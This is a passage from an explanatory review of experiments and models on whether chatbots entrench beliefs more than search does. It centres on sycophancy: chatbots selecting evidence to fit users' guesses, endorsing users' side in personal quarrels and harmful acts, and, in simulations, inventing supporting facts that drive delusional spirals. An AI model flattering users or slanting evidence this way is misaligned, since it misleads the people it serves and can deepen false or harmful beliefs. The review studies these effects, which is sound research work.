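In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed and another to argue for a randomly chosen side. Together, these versions had no detectable effect on knowledge compared with ordinary GPT-4o (0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12). The same averaging problem applies here, and more seriously, so this result doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless. A sycophantic chatbot should strengthen true beliefs in some people and false beliefs in others, and one that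 argues for a random side should push people in both directions. Either could affect nearly every user while barely changing the average. The experiment also didn't compare these versions with search.

Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, scored each person's change in opinion relative to their starting position. They randomly assigned 194 people to a search engine or a chatbot based on gpt-5-mini, and asked them to look into one of four statements, such as "Bottled water should be banned" or "Students should have to wear school uniforms". Participants could use the tool as much as they liked. Chatbot users spent an average of 479 seconds on it, compared with 329 for search users.

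The percentages in the paper imply 98 chatbot users and 96 search users.

| Attitude afterwards | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Strengthened | 16.3% | 17.7% |
| Weakened | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| Changed sides | 5.1% | 3.1% |

Chatbot and search users had almost identical results, and neither tool seems to have entrenched people overall. Among chatbot users, 16 became more extreme and 17 weakened their views or changed sides, compared with 17 and 14 among search users. Certainty afterwards was also almost the same, at 4.37 out of 5 for chatbot users and 4.36 for search users.

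How much does this rule out? The share whose attitude strengthened was 1.4 points lower with the chatbot. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.163 × 0.837 / 98 + 0.177 × 0.823 / 96) ≈ 0.054

or 5.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval from about −12 to +9 points. So the chatbot could have entrenched 12 fewer people in every hundred than search did, or 9 more. The upper figure would be half as many again as with search, which would matter a great deal if it applied to everyone who uses chatbots.

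Yu and colleagues designed the experiment to measure learning and treated attitudes as exploratory. They chose their sample size to detect a moderate difference in learning, about half a standard deviation, but found no difference there either. Chatbot users came up with 2.8 new arguments on average and search users with 2.6, and both groups justified their opinions equally well. That contrasts with Melumad and Yun's results, perhaps because people already know the main arguments about school uniforms. About 70% of the participants lived in sub-Saharan Africa, and none of the topics was as politically charged as immigration, so partisans in other countries might respond differently.

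A larger experiment, on climate change, also included a group that looked nothing up. In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,201 Americans already concerned about climate change and assigned them to use a personalised chatbot with climate knowledge, an ordinary chatbot, web search or none of these. Participants then ranked personal actions by how much they reduce emissions. Users of the personalised chatbot made smaller errors than people who used the ordinary chatbot or looked nothing up, but their errors weren't reliably smaller than those of search users (p = 0.057).

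Users of the personalized chatbot expressed stronger intentions to take high-impact actions than search users, averaging 3.56 compared with 3.36. Users of the ordinary chatbot averaged 3.43, closer to search. Knowing more about the actions' effects didn't seem to explain the personalized chatbot's higher average. A personal conversation may therefore motivate people who already agree with a cause, even when it teaches them little more than a search would.

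Remshard and colleagues recruited only one camp, so they couldn't test whether opposing camps moved apart. But stronger support for climate policies would show participants moving further towards their own side. Average support was 85.8 after the personalised chatbot, 85.6 after a search and 85.3 with neither. The interval for the difference between chatbot and search runs from about −2.0 to 2.4, which rules out all but a small effect. However, the conversations were about personal actions rather than policies, and people with scores that high had little room to go higher.

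### How many people it would take

The other experiments had too few participants to reliably detect a modest effect on attitudes. Researchers need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is often called a small effect. Sharma and colleagues had 40 search users and 75 chatbot users, which gave them the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations. A rough interval for the difference between the groups, based on their published averages, runs from −0.32 to 0.26 points on the six-point scale. Yes-or-no measures require even larger groups. Detecting a five-percentage-point difference in the share of people rated "strengthened" would take about 1,000 people in each group, ten times as many as Yu and colleagues had.

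Luettgau and colleagues did have enough participants to detect a small effect, and they asked about political opinions before and after. If they rescored each person's change according to the side that person started on, their data could test entrenchment much better than any published comparison has.

### Why one-sided questions may not show up in beliefs

It may seem odd that chatbot users asked more one-sided questions and ended up with the same attitudes. But the wording of questions probably has too small an effect to show up in experiments of this size. In Leung and Urminsky's ChatGPT experiment, fully opposite queries left beliefs about half a standard deviation apart on three topics. Switching from queries that all oppose someone's view to queries that all support it raises query balance by 2, from −1 to 1. The chatbot users in the first experiment by Sharma and colleagues had a balance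 only about 0.14 higher than the search users. If the effect on beliefs is proportional, the extra one-sidedness would move them by

0.14 / 2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.035 standard deviations

Researchers would need nearly 13,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect this small. This is a rough calculation that mixes topics and covers a single session, and small effects could add up over years of use. Still, it shows that the finding about queries and the null results about attitudes don't conflict.

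The answers themselves could matter much more. The agreeing chatbot moved attitudes about 0.39 standard deviations further towards people's own side than the neutral one did, roughly ten times as much. That estimate is imprecise, and the researchers had deliberately made the chatbot one-sided. Commercial chatbots fall somewhere between the agreeing and neutral ones. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tests, 62% of the points a chatbot raised supported the side the user already leaned towards.

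None of these experiments compared search with a chatbot that already knew a user's politics from months of conversation, on a topic where the users disagreed. Sharma and colleagues told their chatbot to be neutral, and Yu and colleagues used a custom interface that had no earlier conversations with participants. The climate chatbot was personalized, but its users were all on the same side of the issue.

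## Can an agreeable source mislead a careful reasoner?

The agreeing chatbot in Sharma and colleagues' second experiment probably pushed people further towards their own side, perhaps because they liked hearing that they were right. But Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that an agreeable source can make people surer of a false belief even if they have no wish to hold it and apply Bayes' rule perfectly. They only have to be wrong about how the source chose its evidence.

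### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

Suppose a user has some initial evidence, d₀, and is considering several hypotheses that might explain it. Her belief in each hypothesis h is p(h | d₀). She then consults a source:

1. She picks one hypothesis, h\*, and states it. Her chance of picking each one equals her belief in it, so someone who is 60% sure of a claim states it 60% of the time.
2. The source replies with a new piece of evidence, d₁. An unbiased source would draw this from the real world, whatever she had said. A sycophantic source draws it from p(d | h\*), the evidence one would expect to see if h\* were true.
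3. She assumes that d₁ is unbiased and applies Bayes' rule, where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

To find the average result for many such users, we multiply each possible new belief by the chance of seeing the evidence that leads to it, then add up the results. With the sycophantic source, the chance of seeing d₁ is Σ p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀). This is the same as the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel:

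average new belief in h = Σ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

The last sum adds the probabilities of every possible d₁, so it equals 1 and the average belief doesn't change. The source supplies evidence in exactly the proportions the users already expected, so as a group they get no closer to the truth.

Each user still becomes more certain of the hypothesis she stated if the source keeps basing its evidence on it. Suppose 100 users are each 60% sure of a false claim. After a long exchange, about 60 of them will be almost certain that it's true and about 40 almost certain that it's false, so their average belief in the claim is still 60%. An unbiased source would eventually have led all 100 to the truth.

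### Five reports about a supplement

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly an agreeable source can mislead a careful reasoner. Suppose a supplement doesn't prevent colds, but 30% of reports about it say that it does. If it did work, 70% of reports would say so. A user who is 60% sure that it works says so and then reads five reports. Each favourable report multiplies her odds by 7/3 and each unfavourable one by 3/7, so a favourable and an unfavourable report cancel each other out.

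An unbiased source gives her an average of 1.5 favourable reports and 3.5 unfavourable ones, which is a net two against. Her odds start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and end at

1.5 × (3/7)² ≈ 0.28

or a belief of about 22%. A source that always picks reports as if the supplement worked gives her a net two in favour, which raises her odds to 1.5 × (7/3)² ≈ 8.2, or 89%. (These figures average her log-odds, the scale on which separate pieces of evidence add up. Any one user's five reports would vary.)

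| Share of reports chosen to fit her claim | Favourable reports out of five | Belief if she assumes the source is unbiased | Belief if she knows its habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 22% | 22% |
| Half | 2.5 | 60% | 49% |
| All | 3.5 | 89% | 60% |

Suppose a careful reasoner claims that a supplement works, and knows that the source chooses every report to fit her claim. The reports shouldn't change her mind, because she would see 70% favourable reports whether or not the supplement worked. When the source chooses only half the reports this way, she would see 70% favourable reports if the supplement worked and 50% if it didn't. She can still learn something from them, though less than from an unbiased source.

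A second user is 40% sure that the supplement works and tells the source that it doesn't. He happens to be right, so the fully agreeable source gives him the same mix of reports as an unbiased one would, and his belief that the supplement works falls to 11%. The two users started 20 percentage points apart and end up 78 points apart, although neither cared what the answer was. With the unbiased source, they would have ended up 11 points apart.

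Sycophantic advice doesn't always drive people apart, however, because it can also contain real information. In a model by Conlon and Schwardmann, a chatbot receives an honest signal about some quantity and shifts its answer towards whatever the user is leaning towards. Two users with opposite leanings both hear the same signal, but with opposite slants. The gap between their estimates changes by

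w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − initial gap]

where w is the weight they give to the advice. Suppose their estimates are 4 points apart and w is one half. If the chatbot shifts its answer by 1 point and both users expect this, they correct for it and the gap halves to 2. If neither expects any slant, it still shrinks to 3. It grows only if the slant they fail to expect is more than 2 points, half the initial gap.

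Batista and Griffiths' source is an extreme case because its evidence contains no information about the world beyond what the user has already said. Commercial chatbots usually supply some real information, so whether they bring people's views closer together or push them further apart depends on how much they slant that information and how much users correct for the slant.

### Search engines in the same model

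A search engine that answers a one-sided query also fits the model. Someone who types "supplement prevents colds" has stated h\*, and the engine returns pages that resemble the evidence she'd expect if it were true. If she treats those pages as a fair sample of what is known, she makes the same mistake as the chatbot user. The calculation depends only on how strongly the user's view shapes the evidence and whether she allows for that. Batista and Griffiths see a difference in kind, because search engines select from existing pages while chatbots write new text, but that difference does not itself change the calculation.

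Search engines are probably less likely than chatbots to reinforce a user's opinion. Most queries in Leung and Urminsky's studies took no side, so they gave the engine little indication of what the user believed, whereas earlier messages to a chatbot may already reveal the user's opinion. When Kobayashi and colleagues told people to look for information they would agree with about a false rumour, belief fell most among those who had been inclined to believe it, perhaps because the available facts limit what a search engine can return.

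It's less clear that search users are better at noticing a slant, though seeing several headlines at once should help. When Leung and Urminsky secretly gave people results about only the benefits or only the risks of a food, both groups found the results about equally useful and relevant. People may not be able to tell from a page of relevant results that there is another side.

### The test with number triples

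Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task in which the rule was "all three numbers are even". After seeing 2-4-6, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them another triple, and they guessed again, for three rounds in total. They couldn't propose triples of their own, so any bias in the evidence came from the chatbot.

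The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot. One version showed triples that fitted the person's latest guess, and another showed triples that did not fit it. A third took random even numbers from a prepared list, whatever the person had guessed. The default version had no instructions about how to choose triples.

| Triples shown | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
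|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot therefore became slightly more confident, although about 94% of them had the wrong rule. People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often, and their confidence fell sharply, as it should when evidence contradicts a guess. Random triples may have worked better than deliberate counterexamples because they ruled out more hypotheses. A deliberate counterexample such as 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by 2" but still fits "even numbers in increasing order", which is also wrong.

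The comparison with random triples is the most striking result, but the researchers hadn't planned it as one of their main tests. In their planned comparison, the default chatbot's success rate was 8.2 percentage points lower than that of triples that broke the guess, with a 95% interval from 16.6 points lower to 0.1 points higher. The difference is significant (p = 0.043) only because they used a one-sided test. They also conclude that the default chatbot and the one that fitted people's guesses were statistically equivalent for discovery. But they counted any difference of up to 11.9 points as equivalent, a range wide enough to include a version with three times the default's success rate.

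Unequal dropout also complicates the results. In the random group, 16.1% of people never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose triples fitted their guess. Perhaps people who felt lost were more likely to quit. Dropout probably can't explain the gap in discovery, though. If a similar share of the random group gave no final guess, and all of them would have failed, the group's success rate would fall only to about 25%.

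The experiment also doesn't show why the default chatbot chose confirming triples. It may have done so to please people, but Batista and Griffiths suggest other possible reasons, such as treating a stated guess as a request to verify it or continuing the most obvious pattern. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to validate people's thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of that group found the rule. That is more than with the default chatbot, though the difference could be due to chance. This suggests that the choice of evidence matters more than praise.

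The experiment didn't include a search engine, so it can't show that chatbots mislead people more than search does. It does support the claim that people can be misled without motivated reasoning, since participants had no stake in the rule. For the same reason, it provides little evidence about political beliefs, where people start with much stronger views.

### How a belief can run away

Some people have become convinced of bizarre ideas after long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether sycophancy alone could cause this by simulating a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. She starts with 50% confidence in each answer. In each round she states an opinion, saying "safe" or "dangerous" with probability equal to her current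 confidence in that answer. The chatbot privately sees two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer, and reports one of them. She then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

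Users almost never became deluded when the chatbot was impartial. Delusion became significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and when all of them were, half the users ended up deluded. A chatbot that invented facts at random also deluded users, but fewer of them, because its inventions didn't depend on what the user believed. Sycophantic inventions repeat the user's own opinion back to her, and she then states it more often.

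These assumptions imply a tipping point, a level of belief in the false answer above which the next reply is more likely to strengthen that belief than weaken it. The figures below are calculated from the model's settings and don't appear in the paper.

| Sycophantic replies | Tipping point if the chatbot can invent facts | Tipping point if it reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | None |
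| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a more general mathematical analysis, also finds a threshold beyond which sycophantic feedback strengthens what a person already believes.

Chandra and colleagues take 50–70% as a rough estimate of how often real chatbots are sycophantic, based on earlier tests. That may be too high here because, according to Batista and Griffiths, chatbots in those tests were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases but switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. The simulated conversations are also long. Each reply changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so going from 50% to 99% takes at least twelve replies on the same side. Three agreeable replies would take the user only to 77%.

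### Banning false statements and warning users

Chandra and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to restrict the chatbot to true facts, which reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a fully sycophantic chatbot that can't lie will still give her a true fact that supports her view 64% of the time, because it can choose between two facts. An impartial chatbot would do so only 40% of the time.

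Biased examples can mislead people even when they know the examples are biased. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* reports an experiment in which people saw successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, then bet on a new company. Although participants acknowledged the bias in the examples, those who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a company founded by a dropout than those who had seen graduates.

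The second remedy was to warn the simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She wasn't told how often, so she had to estimate that from its replies. The warning lowered the spiral rate much further. The chart for warned users goes up to only 1.5%, compared with 60% for unwarned ones, according to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*. The rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10–50% of replies were sycophantic. When more than half were, the flattery became easy to detect and the user learned to ignore the chatbot. She avoided delusion, but her belief about vaccines stayed near 50% because she learned little from the replies.

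Someone who understands the source correctly can become 99% sure of the false answer in at most about 1% of conversations. The warned user's odds on the false answer start at 1. They rise in some conversations and fall in others, but their average stays at 1 across the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Being 99% sure means odds of 99 to 1, so if more than one conversation in 99 reached that point, the average would exceed 1. The occasional delusion among warned users is therefore within the error rate that 99% confidence permits. The paper's dramatic results come from users who calculate perfectly but wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial.

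When users had been warned, a chatbot restricted to true facts caused more spirals than one that could lie, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

Real people are unlikely to allow for a slant as precisely as the warned user does. Enke, in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied people whose source shared information because it resembled what they already believed. A substantial fraction of them treated the average of the information they saw as the average of all the information. Suspecting a slant may not be enough to correct for it either. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy, but his delusion continued.

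*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found some evidence of the feedback loop in real chat logs from people with delusions. In these logs, 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. But all of these users had already become delusional, so the logs can't show how often an agreeable chatbot has this effect on people in general.

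## Do agreeable chatbots make people more extreme in experiments?

In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users became deluded because they assumed a sycophantic chatbot was impartial. Real people may be more suspicious or pay less attention, so researchers have also run experiments on them.

These experiments make two different comparisons. One is between a chatbot instructed to agree with users and a less agreeable chatbot, which tests whether agreement can affect people's beliefs. The other is between an ordinary chatbot and no conversation on the topic, which tests whether the products people already use make them more extreme. Agreement could have a large effect in the first comparison even if ordinary chatbots do no harm in the second, because ordinary chatbots agree less consistently and also tell people things they didn't know.

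### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) made both comparisons on political topics, in three experiments with 3,285 people. Other researchers were still citing it as a working paper in October 2026. In the first experiment, described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and rated both again. The chatbot validated whatever one group believed. It questioned a second group's beliefs and offered other perspectives. A third group used GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs.

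*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The two chatbots left people about 5 points apart in extremity, but nearly half of that difference came from the disagreeable one moderating people's views. Without the control group, the researchers could have attributed the whole difference to agreement.

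GPT-4o without special instructions didn't significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would. Conlon and Schwardmann also read the paper as finding that standard models had no effect. But the first experiment had only roughly 270 people in each group, so it could have missed an effect half as large as the agreeable chatbot's.

The second experiment repeated the procedure with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three other topics (abortion, immigration and universal healthcare). The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave people facts that supported or challenged their view, while others only validated or disagreed with them. People given supporting facts ended up more extreme than people given challenging ones. When the chatbot gave no facts, whether it agreed made no difference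 to how extreme people's views were. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

This fits the number-triple experiment by Batista and Griffiths, in which the choice of evidence seemed to matter more than praise. It also means that a company could make its chatbot less gushing but no less likely to entrench beliefs, if the chatbot kept selecting facts to suit the user.

Talking to an agreeable chatbot also made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, much as Sharma and colleagues' participants had noticed a slant only when it went against them.

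Another experiment, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), found that people changed their opinions more after talking to a chatbot that opposed their views than to one that reinforced them, although they trusted the opposing chatbot less. The reinforcing chatbot also led people to express more agreement with someone else when they later discussed the topic online. They may only have picked up a polite way of talking, but this result complicates the worry about echo chambers, because we wouldn't expect people whose views had hardened to agree more.

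### Personal quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people seeking advice about their own behaviour. They first compared 11 models with human advisers. The models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

The 49% figure is easy to misread as a relative increase. On general requests for advice, people approved of the person's actions in 39% of cases and the models in about 87% on average, a difference of 48 percentage points. (The Decoder gives the range across models as 38 to 55 points.) So the models approved more than twice as often as people did, rather than one and a half times as often. Cheng and colleagues also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is to blame in a quarrel. They chose only posts whose writers the readers had blamed, so human approval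 was zero by design, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models' approval rate was 47%. The 49% is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47, which is 48.7.

The rates also leave out most of the replies to the advice questions and the harmful statements, because Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. For the harmful statements, that left a median of 1,432 replies per model. If 47% of those approved, explicit approval made up about a tenth of all the replies. Some of the uncounted replies may have approved implicitly, such as by helping with the plan without comment.

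Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined having written one of four Reddit posts that readers had condemned but GPT-4o had defended. They read a single reply that either approved of the writer's behaviour or condemned it. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them.

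Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the average rating of people who got approval minus the average rating of people who got disapproval.

| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel (801 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
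| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The replies also affected the letters people wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had got disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had got approval. Neither a warmer tone nor the supposed author (AI or human) detectably changed the two ratings. People who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who thought a human had written it, but it influenced them just as much, so labelling advice as coming from an AI is unlikely to protect people.

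All of these differences are between people who received approval and people who received disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because people often took neutral replies as approval, and no group that received no advice. The differences could therefore come from approval making people surer of themselves, disapproval making them less sure, or both. In the gun control experiment, each effect accounted for about half of the difference.

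The live conversations come closest to ordinary use, because the agreeable chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do. The results suggest that a typical chatbot leaves people surer that they were right than a critical one would. But we can't tell whether people end up surer than if they hadn't asked a chatbot at all.

Being more certain isn't always a mistake, either. In a 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues say they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts so that people's views could change. Nobody established who was at fault, so some people in the critical group may have become willing to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

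### Everyday decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann compared talking to an ordinary chatbot with having no conversation, on a much wider range of questions. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study. They decided, for example, how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, or how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. After reading about a decision, they said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions straight away, and made others after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one with an extra instruction to make them feel confident about their leaning.

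The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It favoured the user's leaning in 62% of its points, which means it made 63% more supporting points than opposing ones. If people had taken those points as a fair summary, they should have moved further towards the side they started on.

They moved the other way. The table shows how far each group's average choice shifted, in standard deviations, compared with people who had no conversation. "Leaning up" means favoring the higher number, such as investing more in the stock fund.

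| | Ordinary chatbot | Extra-agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Points supporting the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Shift among people leaning up | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Shift among people leaning down | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Change in the gap between them | −0.22 | −0.03 |

Without a conversation, the two groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. The extra-agreeable version removed most of this convergence, which shows that agreement affects people. But it didn't push the groups further apart than they were without a conversation (p = 0.34). The 95% interval for its effect runs from about −0.10 to 0.04, so any divergence must have been very small on average.

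The extra-agreeable version may have come close to widening the gap, however. Raising the share of supporting points from 62% to 77% reduced convergence by 0.18 standard deviations, and if that trend continued, the gap would start to grow at about 80%. This is a rough extrapolation from two versions of one chatbot, but it suggests that current products are some way from that level, at least on decisions like these. All 102 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested were less one-sided than the extra-agreeable version, and about three quarters were less one-sided than the ordinary one.

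Two conversations that the researchers reproduce illustrate the difference. In one decision, people choose how much of $3 to put into a fund that is multiplied by 1.2 and split equally among three players. One participant was leaning towards contributing little. The ordinary chatbot calculated that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the participant, but it pointed out the gain to the group and suggested a moderate amount. The participant put in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning got the extra-agreeable version, which praised their instincts and did no arithmetic, and that participant put in nothing. These are single examples, and the two people may have differed from the start.

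The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions. Only one, about the price of coffee, showed any sign of widening (p = 0.054), and chance could easily produce one such result among 30. The narrowing did not differ reliably between decisions with a correct answer and those without one, or between moral and non-moral decisions.

The headline figure of 0.22 is probably too high, though. Three of the decisions offered only two options. Someone who already favours one of two options can only switch to the other, so even random changes of mind can make two groups look more alike. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with ratings of how sure people were that an option was right, the overall convergence fell to 0.13.

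People also became more confident that they had made the best decision, but no more confident that the side they had first leaned towards was correct. They seem to have grown surer of their final choices, which were on average more moderate, rather than more entrenched in their initial views.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's views further apart. The survey had just asked about sycophancy, which may have encouraged that answer. Of the few who predicted convergence, nearly three quarters thought sycophancy would backfire, for instance by making people suspicious enough to reconsider. If that were right, the more agreeable version should have produced more convergence, but it produced less.

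### Whether people allow for flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect a chatbot to take their side, so they discount some of what it tells them but still learn from the rest. In their model of two users with opposite leanings, only slant that the users don't expect can push them apart.

Several results fit this account. The extra-agreeable version, which presumably went beyond what people were used to, weakened convergence. People who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than less frequent users (p = 0.02), as expected if experience teaches people what to discount. The ordinary chatbot also reduced people's errors on questions with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations, so they were learning from it. Convergence was greater when the chatbot stated more facts.

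The evidence that people learned from the chatbot is much stronger than the evidence that they discounted its flattery. In the same model, people who expect no slant still converge if the slant is small enough, so convergence doesn't show that anyone corrected for it. Frequent users may also differ from other people in education or in how well they ask questions. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered agreeable chatbots unbiased, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people routinely adjust for bias. Perhaps people allow for a familiar amount of agreement without thinking of it as bias, but neither experiment tests this.

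A simpler explanation is that even a sycophantic conversation raised many points people hadn't considered. More than a third of the ordinary chatbot's points went against the user. The researchers found no sign that opposing points had more influence because they were newer to people, or that praise made criticism easier to accept. People also didn't converge more when they chatted longer, so extra time to think probably wasn't the reason.

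### Whether people want more agreement

If users preferred ever more agreeable chatbots, companies would have a reason to build them, and the convergence might not last. After each conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how useful and enjoyable it had been and whether they wanted the same chatbot again. For a small random share of participants, the answer to the last question determined which chatbot they got later, so people had some reason to answer it honestly.

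The extra agreement slightly reduced all three. On five-point scales, people rated the extra-agreeable version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, from an average of about 65%, though this last difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. These effects are too small to show that people dislike being agreed with, but they are some evidence against people strongly wanting more agreement.

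Cheng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their participants trusted the agreeable chatbot more, rated its answers as better and were about 13% more willing to return to it. Rathje and colleagues' participants also preferred agreeable chatbots. But both studies compared agreeable chatbots with ones that disapproved or argued, so these preferences don't necessarily mean that people want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already provide.

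No group in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment used a chatbot that was somewhat less agreeable than the ordinary one. That comparison would be more useful to a company deciding whether to reduce sycophancy, since it would show whether the company would lose users by doing so.

### How far the results conflict

The three sets of experiments seem to disagree, but most of the disagreement disappears once their comparisons are kept apart.

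| | More agreeable chatbot compared with a less agreeable one | Ordinary chatbot compared with no conversation on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues (gun control) | About 5 points more extreme | No significant increase in extremity |
| Cheng and colleagues (own quarrels) | 1.04 points surer of being right | Not tested |
| Conlon and Schwardmann (decisions) | Gap 0.18 standard deviations wider | Gap 0.22 standard deviations narrower |

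In all three experiments, more agreeable chatbots left people further towards their own side than less agreeable ones did. Neither of the two experiments that compared an ordinary chatbot with no conversation on the topic found that the chatbot made people more extreme. Much of the alarm about these results comes from treating the middle column as a description of ordinary use.

Compared with no conversation on the topic, Rathje and colleagues' agreeable chatbot made people more extreme, while Conlon and Schwardmann's extra-agreeable one didn't. The difference in topics may explain this. Many Americans have held a view on gun control for years, and it often goes with their party. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had formed their leanings a minute or two earlier, after reading about an unfamiliar choice, and had little reason to defend them. The most political question was about an invented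 policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation, and it didn't mention a party. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects where people's identities are involved.

The chatbot's instructions may matter as much as the topic. Conlon and Schwardmann's extra-agreeable chatbot still devoted 23% of its points to the other side, and a version that left those out might have polarized people on everyday decisions too. Researchers would need to test the same chatbots on both kinds of question to separate the two explanations. Ordinary GPT-4o had no significant effect when people discussed gun control, which suggests that a charged topic isn't enough by itself, though that test was fairly small.

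A chatbot has almost no independent information about a personal quarrel. It can calculate the return on a contribution to a shared fund, or look up what happened after a country changed its gun laws, but its only information about a user's argument with their sister is what the user has typed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, people converge because they receive the same honest signal. A quarrel provides no such signal, so the chatbot can draw only on the user's account and general advice. It could help most by suggesting how the sister might see the argument, but Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective. Agreement therefore seems more likely to do harm in quarrels than in decisions with facts to look up, though none of these experiments compared an ordinary chatbot with no advice for people in a quarrel.

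### What follows without a search group

None of these experiments included people who used a search engine, so they can't show whether chatbots entrench beliefs more than search does. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a few minutes of searching might have narrowed the gap in participants' decisions by more or less than the 0.22 standard deviations by which the ordinary chatbot narrowed it. Luettgau and colleagues had a search group in their UK trial, but they tested their agreeable chatbot separately, so their results don't provide this comparison either.

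Still, an ordinary chatbot didn't make people's views on everyday decisions more extreme on average, so if search turned out to be better, it would have to be because search brought their views closer together than the chatbot did. Researchers would then want to know which facts the chatbot had left out, and would have less reason to worry about its tone.

A search engine may be the wrong comparison for quarrels. Someone who searches for advice after an argument with their sister finds general articles and other families' stories, but no verdict on their own argument. Before chatbots, anyone who wanted a verdict had to ask a friend or post on a forum. In the cases Cheng and colleagues chose, forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

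## Can talking to a chatbot loosen a belief?

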